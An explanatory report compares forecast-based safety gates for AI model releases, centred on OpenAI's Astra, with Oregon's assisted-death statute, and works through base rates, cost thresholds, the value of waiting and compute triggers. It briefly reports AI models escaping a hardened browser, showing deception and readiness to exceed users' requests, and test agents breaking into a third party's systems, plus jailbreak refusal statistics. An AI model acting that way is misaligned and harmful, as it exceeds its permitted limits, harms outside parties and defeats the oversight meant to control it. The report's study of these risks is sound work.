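# Safety rules that make irreversible actions depend on uncertain forecasts

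## What it means to make an irreversible action depend on a forecast

Some safety rules permit an action only if a forecast gives a certain result. For example, a doctor may help a patient to die if the patient probably has less than six months to live, and an AI company may release a model if its staff judge the model unlikely to help anyone cause a catastrophe. This report calls such rules gates. The most important gates apply to irreversible actions, meaning actions whose main effects nobody can undo without unacceptable harm or expense. Medicine and criminal law have used these gates for decades. AI companies adopted them recently. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its first version in December 2023.

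### Two gates and their parts

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to release a model called Astra. The company first disclosed on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that Astra had done so well in early tests that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of skill at cyberattack. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new standard. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded from further tests that Astra was at the Critical level, but that new safeguards reduced the danger enough for release. In one example, Astra had broken out of a hardened web browser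 and run commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI released the model two days later, along with a *Safety overview* (2026). It then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had shown high levels of deception and a readiness to go beyond what users asked of it, as Ray (2026) reported on September 28 in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

The medical case is older, and its rule is a statute. *Oregon's Death with Dignity Act* (Oregon Health Authority) allows a capable adult to ask a doctor for a lethal drug if the patient has an incurable disease that "will, within reasonable medical judgment, produce death within six months". A second doctor must examine the patient and the records and confirm the diagnosis in writing. At least 15 days must normally pass between the first request and the prescription.

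The two gates have the same six parts.

| Part | Release of an AI model (OpenAI) | Assisted death (Oregon) |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Making the model available to users | Prescribing a lethal drug, which the patient may then take |
| Forecast | What the model could enable, and how well safeguards would hold | How long the patient will live |
| Threshold | A described level of ability, then a judgment that safeguards suffice | Death within six months |
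| Default | With Astra, stricter controls while the tests were inconclusive | No prescription unless both doctors agree |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, on advice from an internal group | The attending doctor and a consulting doctor |
| Later review | A board committee, which can review the decision, and the full board, which can reverse it | A state agency, which checks a sample of records each year |

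The entries for OpenAI come mostly from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Constantin (2026) reported in August that a new version was coming, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so the details may change.

Neither threshold includes a probability. An Oregon doctor has to judge that the disease will kill within six months, but the Act doesn't specify whether 55% confidence is enough or 95% is needed. OpenAI's managers have to judge that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm is defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but there is no figure for "sufficiently". Two careful people could interpret the evidence the same way and still disagree about whether to allow the action.

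A rule's default determines who has to prove what. Oregon places the burden on the case for permission, so a patient gets no prescription from that process if the second doctor will not confirm the prognosis. OpenAI was similarly cautious in August, when it applied stricter controls to Astra because it could not rule out a danger. Its written policy is looser. If a model's automated test scores stay below levels fixed in advance, the advisory group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous ability and recommend nothing further. A weak test can therefore let a model through without anyone having shown that it is safe.

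OpenAI's board can review a decision and overturn it while some harm can still be prevented, whereas the Oregon Health Authority reports breaches of the statute to the relevant licensing board, possibly after the patient has died. The Act protects anyone who complies with it in good faith, so an honest prognosis that proves wrong is not in itself a breach.

### Opposite directions

A false positive, which is a result that reports something that isn't there, has opposite effects at OpenAI and in Oregon. OpenAI's testers look for danger, and if they find it, the company holds back or restricts the model, at least until it has safeguards it trusts. A false positive there means that a harmless model is held back or restricted. Oregon's doctors look for approaching death, and finding it allows a lethal prescription, so a false positive gives one to somebody who might have lived for years.

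It is safer to name the errors by whether the rule allows or blocks the action. A mistaken permission occurs when the rule allows the action even though the condition for allowing it was not met, and a mistaken refusal occurs when the rule blocks the action even though the condition was met.

| | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| AI release (test for danger) | Mistaken refusal | Mistaken permission |
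| Assisted death (test for approaching death) | Mistaken permission | Mistaken refusal |

Both terms depend on whether the rule's condition was actually met, whatever happens afterwards. If a company wrongly concludes that a model cannot help with a serious attack and releases it, that is a mistaken permission even if nobody ever tries to use the model for one. Releasing a very dangerous model is not a mistake under OpenAI's policy if the safeguards actually work, because the condition for release concerns the risk that remains once they are in place.

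A release can also contain thousands of smaller gates. Astra's safeguards have to decide whether to allow each request, and they make both kinds of error. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% were small-scale mistaken permissions. OpenAI also warned that its monitoring would sometimes make mistaken refusals by stopping legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems.

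### How hard an action is to undo

Death is the most extreme irreversible outcome. But the Oregon gate controls the prescription, and the patient can still change their mind at any time before taking the drug. Some AI gates instead control the irreversible step itself.

The clearest example of an irreversible action is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with adequate computers can use to run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that weights, once released, "cannot be recalled". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that people who download the weights can copy them, alter them, run them privately and pass them on, all out of the developer's sight. A modest amount of further training can also remove the model's safeguards. The copies cross borders, so a company that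 releases weights based on its own forecast makes that decision for every country. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of such models as a shared international concern because of this spread across borders.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open-weight releases one-directional. A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but cannot take them back once they are published. If the developer then learns that the model is too dangerous, only other people can respond, for example by strengthening the defenses of likely targets. This gives a developer a reason to take the reversible steps first. When the Chinese company Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model, it first had vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access through its own servers,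 and finally published the weights.

Still, publishing weights is less final than a death. The loss of control is permanent, but the harm depends on what people then do with the model. Tse and colleagues note that a model adds little risk if it can only do what cheap existing tools already do, that the largest models need substantial computing power to run, and that defenders can use open weights too. The need for computing power limits the risk less than it seems to, since one well-equipped group can remove the safeguards and share the modified model with everyone else.

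If a model's weights are stolen, the developer loses control of them as it would after a release, but without having chosen to. A thief may keep the copy private, so fewer people may get to use it, but the developer may also never learn who has it. A gate at release can't prevent a theft that happens months earlier. For this reason OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, whether or not it plans a release, and the controls it announced for Astra in August included stronger protection and encryption of the weights. The model itself can also cause harm before release. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents taking one of OpenAI's cyberattack tests broke into a third party's systems.

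A hosted model, which users reach only through the developer's servers, is the easiest kind to withdraw. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's AI models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* reported that the order came three days after Fable 5's public launch. The ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company said it had no option but to switch both models off for everybody (Fortune, 2026). Agencies within the same government department had tested and approved Fable days before the launch, according to people close to the matter cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). A later review therefore overturned the approval within about a week, and access stopped. The Hacker News (2026) relayed a report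 that officials had acted because they feared a group linked to China had already gained access. If that was right, the withdrawal could not undo whatever the group had already learned or done.

A refusal is usually easier to reverse than an action, since the refused action remains available. OpenAI, for example, can reconsider a shelved model. But a refusal, or even a delay, can also be final. Oregon's legislature recognized this in 2019, when it let doctors skip the waiting periods for patients who would probably die before those periods ended. Something similar can happen with software. If a restricted model would have found a flaw for a defender, but an attacker finds it first, releasing the model a month later does not undo the break-in. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

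### What a "90% accurate" test does at a gate

How often each error occurs depends on the test and on how common the danger is, and people have poor intuition for the second factor. Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases are dangerous, and a test correctly classifies 90% of the dangerous cases and 90% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as dangerous | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Cleared | 2 | 882 | 884 |
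| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call the share of dangerous cases that the test flags its sensitivity (18 of 20). The share of safe cases that it clears is its specificity (882 of 980). The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous, in this example 2%. Of the 116 flagged cases, 98 are safe, which is about 84%. A flag from a test that is right nine times in ten is therefore wrong more than eight times in ten. The reason is that safe cases outnumber dangerous ones 49 to 1, so a small rate of error among the safe ones produces more flags than a high rate of success among the dangerous ones. In general:

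share of flagged cases that are dangerous = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With these numbers, 15.5% of the cases the test flags are dangerous (0.018 ÷ 0.116). If half of all cases were dangerous, 90% of the cases flagged by the same test would be dangerous.

The test is still useful, because a flag raises the chance of danger from 2% to 15.5% and a clearance lowers it to about 0.2%. But the base-rate effect also affects what developers can promise. OpenAI wants its evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, to have "high precision and high recall". Recall is another word for sensitivity, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. No test has a fixed precision, because precision falls as the danger gets rarer. In the example, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 98%, with sensitivity unchanged, for even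 half the flags to be correct.

The effect of the errors in the table depends on whether a flag closes or opens the gate. If a flag means danger and closes the gate, the result is 98 mistaken refusals and 2 mistaken permissions. The same test figures produce 98 mistaken permissions and 2 mistaken refusals if a flag means death within six months and opens the gate.

A base rate of 2% would be far too low for people who ask for a lethal prescription, because they are already seriously ill. Suppose instead that 800 of 1,000 such patients would die within six months. A test that is right 90% of the time, both for patients who would die in that time and for those who would not, approves 740, of whom 20 would have lived longer, and refuses 260, of whom 80 would have died in time. Fewer than 3% of the approvals are wrong, compared with about 31% of the refusals. How far to trust a gate's result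 therefore depends on the base rate among the cases that reach it.

Calibration is a separate property of forecasts that state probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often the events happen. In the first example, a forecaster who gives each flagged case a 15.5% chance of being dangerous is well calibrated, while one who says 90% because the test is "90% accurate" is badly wrong. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful at a gate. Someone who ignored the test and gave all 1,000 cases a 2% chance would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell dangerous cases from safe ones.

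Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Oregon's doctors at least forecast the same kind of event repeatedly, but Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level, so the company had no earlier releases at that level to check its judgment against.

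## Where to set the threshold, and when to wait for a better forecast

The two kinds of error are rarely equally bad. A doctor can prescribe a cheap, safe antibiotic on a reasonable suspicion of infection, but needs to be much surer of the diagnosis before removing a lung. A simple formula sets the threshold according to how bad each error would be. It works well for ordinary losses and badly for catastrophic ones. It also leaves out the option of waiting to find out more, which is often better than deciding immediately.

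### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the action is dangerous, meaning that the gate's condition for allowing it does not hold. Let P be the loss from a mistaken permission and R the loss from a mistaken refusal. Allowing the action has an expected loss of p × P, because the loss P arises only if the action is dangerous. Blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × R, because R arises only if the action was safe. Allowing is better when p × P is smaller than (1 − p) × R, which rearranges to:

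permit only if p < R ÷ (R + P)

| Loss from mistaken permission | Permit only if the probability of danger is below |
|---|---|
| Equal to R | 50% |
| 99 times R | 1% |
| 1,000,000 times R | about one in a million |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so a 5% forecast of danger isn't enough to decide whether to permit the action. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the forecast is well below it. If a mistaken permission is 99 times worse than a mistaken refusal, the threshold is 1%, and the same forecast is five times too high.

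Two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, introduced the medical version in 1975 and later extended it to diagnostic tests in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the treatment threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. A doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above that threshold. This is the same rule with B in place of R and H in place of P, since leaving a sick patient untreated forfeits B. If treatment helps the sick ten times as much as it harms the healthy, the doctor should treat at any probability above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

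Each loss is the harm from the wrong decision minus the harm from the right one. A worked example in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns a harm of 95 to a disease that doctors miss and 15 to one that they treat, since treated patients suffer too. An unneeded intervention has a harm of 5, and correctly leaving a healthy person alone has none. The loss from missing the disease is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold for intervening is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 5.9%. Likewise, if customers can already use a rival's AI model that is nearly as good, they lose only the small difference between the two models when a release is mistakenly refused.

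Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the loss. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would lead to a catastrophe one time in 20. An analyst can set p to 5% and P to one twentieth of the loss from a catastrophe, or set p to 0.25% and P to the full loss. Combining the 0.25% with the reduced loss would make the release look 20 times safer than it is.

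Doctors have not widely adopted the formula. One reason, according to Djulbegovic and colleagues, is that its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors use. That gap could mean that doctors decide badly, or that the losses entered into the formula omit things doctors and patients care about, and the calculation alone is not enough to tell which.

### When the possible loss is catastrophic

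At a ratio of a million to one, the rule needs a forecast that nobody can make. Showing with 95% confidence that something fails less than once in a million tries takes about three million tries without a failure. Tests of dangerous AI abilities often have about ten. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, which the paper notes is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A model that failed all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 26%. The paper's table lists one such model as succeeding less than 5% of the time, which ten attempts cannot show.

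Expert estimates are no more precise. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked a similar question, gave a mean of 50.5% before the discussion began. The audience had chosen to attend and the wording differed, so the gap doesn't reflect disagreement alone. But estimates that differ this much are too imprecise to distinguish a risk of one in 100,000 from one in ten million. They also concern AI as a whole, as do the odds of 10%, 20% and more that alarmed the public in September, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A gate requires an estimate of the risk from the specific release under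 review.

A detailed analysis can produce a much smaller risk estimate, but then most of the risk comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose engineers calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that they have made a serious error, in which case the true risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the figure they calculated.

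When tests can't show whether a risk is above or below the threshold, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to prove that the danger is below one in a million, it can never release anything, because no test could establish that. If critics have to prove that the danger is higher, they may fail for the same reason, and the developer can release everything. Two companies with the same evidence and values could therefore make opposite decisions because their policies assign the burden of proof differently.

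People disagree about whether to make decisions by multiplying a small probability by a very large loss. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) argues for taking small probabilities seriously, because if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He is defending research, which is inexpensive and doesn't rule out any later options. The same calculation is harder to accept when it leads to forbidding something valuable.

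Sebastian Benthall (2026) gives a sceptical reply in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. He treats risk as the product of the hazard, the value exposed to it and the vulnerability of that value. Counting every life until the sun burns out can make the exposure enormous, but the hazard is still just "AI", a term he considers too imprecise for the purpose. The complaint is fair against a calculation that leaves out how the harm would happen. It is weaker against a gate for a specific ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers, and describing a danger vaguely does not make it improbable.

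Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and promises to cause a disaster if you refuse. However little you believe him, he can name a disaster so large that the expected loss exceeds the value of the wallet. A gate that multiplies probability by harm without limit has the same weakness, since anyone can block any action by describing a big enough catastrophe. Refusal can also carry a tiny chance of catastrophe, for instance if the blocked model would have helped to stop a pandemic. P and R are then both huge, and the threshold depends on the ratio between two guesses.

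One solution is to ignore probabilities below some floor. But any floor is arbitrary, and small risks add up. A thousand releases, each with a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, together carry a risk of about 1%. Another solution is to limit how large the losses and gains can be. Economists do this when they assume that extra wealth matters less to people as they get richer, and this assumption greatly changes the threshold.

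*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) asks how much risk of extinction an imaginary planner, acting for everyone, would accept in exchange for faster growth. In its model, the economy grows by 1.75% a year without AI in control. With AI in control, it might grow by 30% a year, but everyone dies at once if the AI's goals conflict with human welfare. The planner discounts future welfare at 3% a year. This applies the cost rule to a single decision, where R is the value of the extra growth and P is the value of the ordinary future that extinction would destroy. The table gives the paper's results, with the implied ratio of the two losses added.

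| Planner's aversion to risk | Highest acceptable chance of extinction | Implied P ÷ R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | about 360 |
| 2 | 0.001% | about 87,000 |

(The text of the paper prints the middle figure as 0.0028%, apparently a slip for the 0.0028 in its table.)

At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of income is worth as much as the one before, so very rapid growth can compensate for a very large risk. At 2, each doubling is worth half the previous one, so there is a limit to how much wealth can add to human welfare. The economist Jones had found the same pattern. In his models, large gains in consumption could justify a one in three chance of extinction at a risk aversion of 1, but the acceptable risk was far lower at 2 or more. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which fit most estimates of how individuals behave. Still, the acceptable risk falls by a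 factor of about 40,000 between the first and last rows of the table. A better forecast of extinction would not narrow that range, because the range depends on how much people value extra wealth.

Caring more about the future doesn't reliably make a planner more cautious. At a risk aversion of 1, a planner who discounts the future by only 0.2% a year would accept an 88% chance of immediate extinction, because the centuries of rapid growth that would follow survival count for so much. Few people would endorse that gamble, so the result is better read as a reason to question the assumptions than as advice.

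### Putting a number on acceptable risk

Some industries state how much risk they accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those two levels, a common standard in safety engineering is to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

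AI companies mostly use descriptions of ability instead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", meaning real help with making a biological weapon, identify a genuine concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's policy zero on whether it expresses its risk tolerance fully in numbers, partly because the policy gives no probabilities. By contrast, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), requires signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk they identify.

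Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a possible numerical rule under which a model must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold because it refers to the harm itself, but it is much harder to check. They therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

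Anterola and colleagues have tried to do this for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They also adjust for how freely people can use the model. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. For a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate that keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require cutting effective exposure to about 1.5% of what unrestricted public access would allow. This implies that unrestricted public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year.

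These figures are illustrative. The success rates, the numbers of attacks and the effects of restricting access are the paper's own assumptions, and the $1 billion benchmark comes from a California law about single incidents, not yearly totals. The conclusion about public access is more reliable than the exact figure. Even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the low end of the estimate, the added harm in the model is still about $13 billion. Whether limiting access to trusted users would be safe enough depends on the assumptions. The paper concludes that the evidence on biological weapons is too weak to support any number, and newer models tend to surpass those tested in laboratory trials before the results are published.

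A fixed cap on expected harm also leaves out the benefits of release, which are half of the cost rule. A limit of $1 billion a year makes sense only if those benefits are worth about $1 billion a year. The cap is far too strict for a model that would save $50 billion in medical costs, and it may be too loose for one that is only slightly better than the model it replaces. Companies that want a simple, comparable cap have to accept that it will sometimes be too strict or too loose for a particular model.

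Uncertainty about the risk is a reason for a stricter threshold. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend building in a margin of safety and settling for thresholds that are "good, not perfect". Part of that margin follows from averaging. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5% should treat it as 2.55%, rather than using the lower figure as a best estimate, and should refuse the action if the threshold is 1%. A further margin makes sense if forecasters have a record of guessing too low, or an incentive to.

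Luise Freese (2026) objects to the whole exercise. *The Threshold Problem* argues that numbers make a political choice look like an engineering problem. Somebody has to decide how much danger other people must live with, and that person may have billions invested in going ahead. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, heard a milder version of this objection at a workshop it held with the UK's AI Security Institute. Its *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* records participants' concern that numbers can conceal the value judgments inside a threshold. They also doubted that AI could copy aviation, since AI systems change quickly, do many different things and have little history of accidents. Other participants replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds.

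Freese is right that no calculation can choose the ratio of P to R, but a company that doesn't state a ratio still chooses one implicitly. If it believes a release has a 1% chance of being dangerous and goes ahead, it has acted as if a mistaken permission were less than 99 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. Koessler and colleagues likewise point out that companies already decide implicitly how much risk to accept. If the company writes the number down, outsiders can object that 99 is far too low for a danger that could kill thousands of people. The company must also disclose its forecast for this to work, because a threshold of 0.1% does little to constrain a release if the same managers can decide in private that the risk is 0.09%.

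Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a limit on the risk of extinction from AI. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasons from nuclear power that if one meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He estimates that current AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. AI executives have given estimates that imply an even larger gap. According to the article, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, puts the risk at 10%, which is at least ten million times Russell's limit. That limit is also lenient, because setting it only 10 to 100 times lower than the nuclear figure treats the death of everyone as only 10 to 100 times worse than a meltdown, unless AI would bring far larger benefits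 than a power station. Russell told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that governments should set the acceptable level for each type of consequence. That would answer the complaint about who decides, but a risk of one in 100 million would still be just as hard to measure.

Ziosi and colleagues suggest that when nobody can estimate the probabilities, other methods may work better than weighing expected costs against benefits, although people have hardly tried them on AI. For example, climate and disaster planners sometimes compare options across many plausible futures and prefer one that gives tolerable results in most of them. For an AI release, this might favor limited access over full release or no release. The method still requires a value judgment, because someone must choose which futures are plausible and which results are tolerable.

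### Whose losses count

In Oregon, the patient who asks for a lethal drug bears most of the loss from a wrong decision. They may lose months or years of life if the request is wrongly granted, or go through the death they wanted to avoid if it is wrongly refused. It seems natural to let the patient decide how bad each mistake would be. Djulbegovic and colleagues build this into their formula by multiplying the threshold by the weight a patient gives to a treatment's harms relative to the illness it prevents. If the threshold is 10% for a patient who weighs the two equally, it is 30% for one who minds the harms of treatment three times as much as the illness. Two patients with the same disease and prognosis can therefore reasonably make different choices.

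But Oregon does not let patients set the threshold themselves. The six-month limit is the same for a patient who would accept a large chance of dying years too early and for one who would accept almost none. One justification is that consent depends on the forecast. A patient who agrees to die because two doctors expect death within months has not agreed to lose ten good years if the doctors are wrong. Consent can justify a risk of error, but only if the patient understands how large the risk is. The doctor's own interests, such as avoiding penalties, should not determine how much the patient's losses count.

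Koessler and colleagues discuss consent as one possible test of whether a risk is acceptable. AI releases mostly fail this test, because nobody asks the people whose hospital or bank might be attacked, and they may never have used the model. A company that counts only its own losses will also set the threshold too high. Suppose refusing to release a safe model would cost $1 billion, releasing a dangerous one would do $499 billion of damage, and the company can lose at most $99 billion before it goes bankrupt. The threshold is then 1% if the company counts only its own losses, but 0.2% if it counts everybody's.

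Individual consent may not be enough, even if everyone gives it. If all eight billion people accept an independent one in 1,000 risk of death, about eight million die and humanity continues. If they instead share a single one in 1,000 risk of all dying together, the expected number of deaths is the same, but humanity could go extinct. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may reasonably be more willing to risk their own lives than to risk humanity, which can recover from the deaths of individuals. They also think the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and company heads who, judging by their careers, seem unusually willing to take such risks. In that case, the threshold in force might be closer to the 45% in their table than to the 0.28%.

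### The value of waiting

A decision-maker can often wait instead of permitting or refusing an action, and waiting is worth more when the action is irreversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. The standard example is whether to develop a piece of wild land. If the owners leave it alone, they can still develop it next year, but if they develop it, they cannot restore it. They can therefore use new information about the land's value only if they have waited.

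Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case acting now gains 10, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case acting now loses 80. The expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1, so acting is better than refusing. The cost rule gives the same result. R is 10 and P is 80, so the threshold is 10 ÷ 90, or about 11%, and the 10% probability of danger is just below it.

Suppose that waiting a year halves the gain but reveals for certain whether the action is dangerous. The decision-maker then goes ahead only if it is safe, so the expected gain is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, compared with 1 from acting now. Waiting is better even for a decision-maker who doesn't dislike risk, because it avoids the loss of 80 and gives up only half of a much smaller gain.

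Economists call the value of such learning quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. A decision-maker who waited but learned nothing new would face a gain of 5 or a loss of 80, choose not to act, and end up with 0. Learning the truth raises that result to 4.5, so the quasi-option value is 4.5. Investment economists use a different measure, developed by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, which is the amount by which waiting beats acting now. It is 3.5 in this example, and it is the number a company needs when deciding whether to delay. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) works out exactly how the two measures are related.

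Real tests sometimes miss dangers, so let q be the probability that waiting reveals the danger if there is one. If there is a danger and waiting does not reveal it, the decision-maker goes ahead and suffers the full loss. The expected gain from waiting becomes 4.5 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 80, or 8q − 3.5, which is more than 1 only if q is above about 0.56. In this example, a year of testing that would catch the danger half the time is therefore not worth the wait.

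False alarms also reduce the value of waiting, but here they reduce it less than missed dangers do. If a test correctly classifies 90% of dangerous cases and 90% of safe ones, waiting and then following the result gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 80 = 3.25, still far better than acting now. With the other figures unchanged, waiting would remain better even if the test wrongly blocked nearly 60% of safe actions.

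It also matters how worried the decision-maker was to begin with. Pauker and Kassirer showed that a doctor should order a test only if the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower one the patient is so likely to be healthy that the doctor should simply not treat, and above the upper one the doctor should treat at once. The same holds for the irreversible action in the example, with a test that is right 90% of the time and a delay that halves the gain:

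| Probability of danger before the test | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 7% | Act now |
| About 7% to 36% | Wait and test |
| Above 36% | Refuse without testing |

So a gate with one threshold often needs a middle setting between yes and no. OpenAI used one in August, when it restricted work on Astra and kept testing. The cost rule alone would have required a yes or no on the August evidence.

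### When delay is the mistake

Waiting is worse than acting now if the delay removes most of the gain. In the example with perfect information, a delay that removes 90% of the gain leaves an expected gain of 0.9, slightly less than the 1 from acting now. The two options are equal when the delay preserves one ninth of the gain. A patient with three weeks to live may get nothing from a better prognosis in a month, which is why Oregon makes an exception to its waiting periods. Delaying the decision for that patient has the same irreversible effect as refusing.

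Waiting can also teach us nothing. If the only way to discover how criminals will use a model is to let people use it, a year in the laboratory has a low q. A small, reversible release would then provide more information than a delay. The cleanest results about option value assume a choice between developing a whole site and developing none of it. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some of these results need changing when people can develop part of the site.

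In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein made the more general point that expecting to learn more later can push today's decision in either direction. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real and, if real, would cost an unprepared company 80. The company can pay 3 for protection now or 10 for the same protection next year. If it will learn nothing before then, it should pay the 3, because the alternatives cost at least 8 on average. But if it will know by next year whether the danger is real, it can wait and pay the 10 only if necessary, at an expected cost of 1, so the prospect of better information is a reason to take fewer precautions today.

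This does not contradict Arrow and Fisher. Spending money on protection early is also irreversible, and the OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be as hard to recover as the damage it prevents. The advice to keep options open is useful only to someone who knows which option is about to close. That is usually clear when the decision is whether to publish a model's weights. It may not be clear when the decision is whether to start an expensive safety program that would take years to build, and a company that waits for proof of danger may leave itself too little time to prepare.

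Competition creates the hardest case. If the company in the original example waits, a rival may release an equally dangerous model in the meantime, causing the same loss of 80 if the danger is real. If waiting gives the company perfect information, its expected result is 4.5 minus 8 times the probability that the rival goes ahead. Acting now looks better once that probability exceeds about 44%. Some companies' commitments do allow for what competitors do. But the rival can make the same calculation, so each company can justify releasing a model by predicting that the other will, although both would do better if both waited. Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds partly because when one company adopts a weaker rule, the others come under pressure to match it. A company's forecast about its rivals also deserves more suspicion than its forecast about its model, because by releasing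 first it can help make the prediction come true.

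## Training compute as a legal trigger

Lawmakers have used training compute as a legal trigger because it can be counted, while nobody can reliably measure the probability of a catastrophe. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. When the total passes a fixed threshold, the developer is legally required to find out whether the model is dangerous, which is harder than counting operations.

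### Counting the operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives four reasons to use compute as a trigger. Models have become more capable fairly predictably as developers trained them with more compute. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing confidential details of the model. It is also expensive, so a rule based on it mostly affects rich companies. The study concludes that other measures do worse on these points. Raman and colleagues describe compute as the common first measure for choosing which models to examine, but note that nobody has standardized how to measure it.

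For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments in the training data. The factor of 6 is used because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and adjusting the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 3.6 times the threshold in European law and about a third of the threshold in California law.

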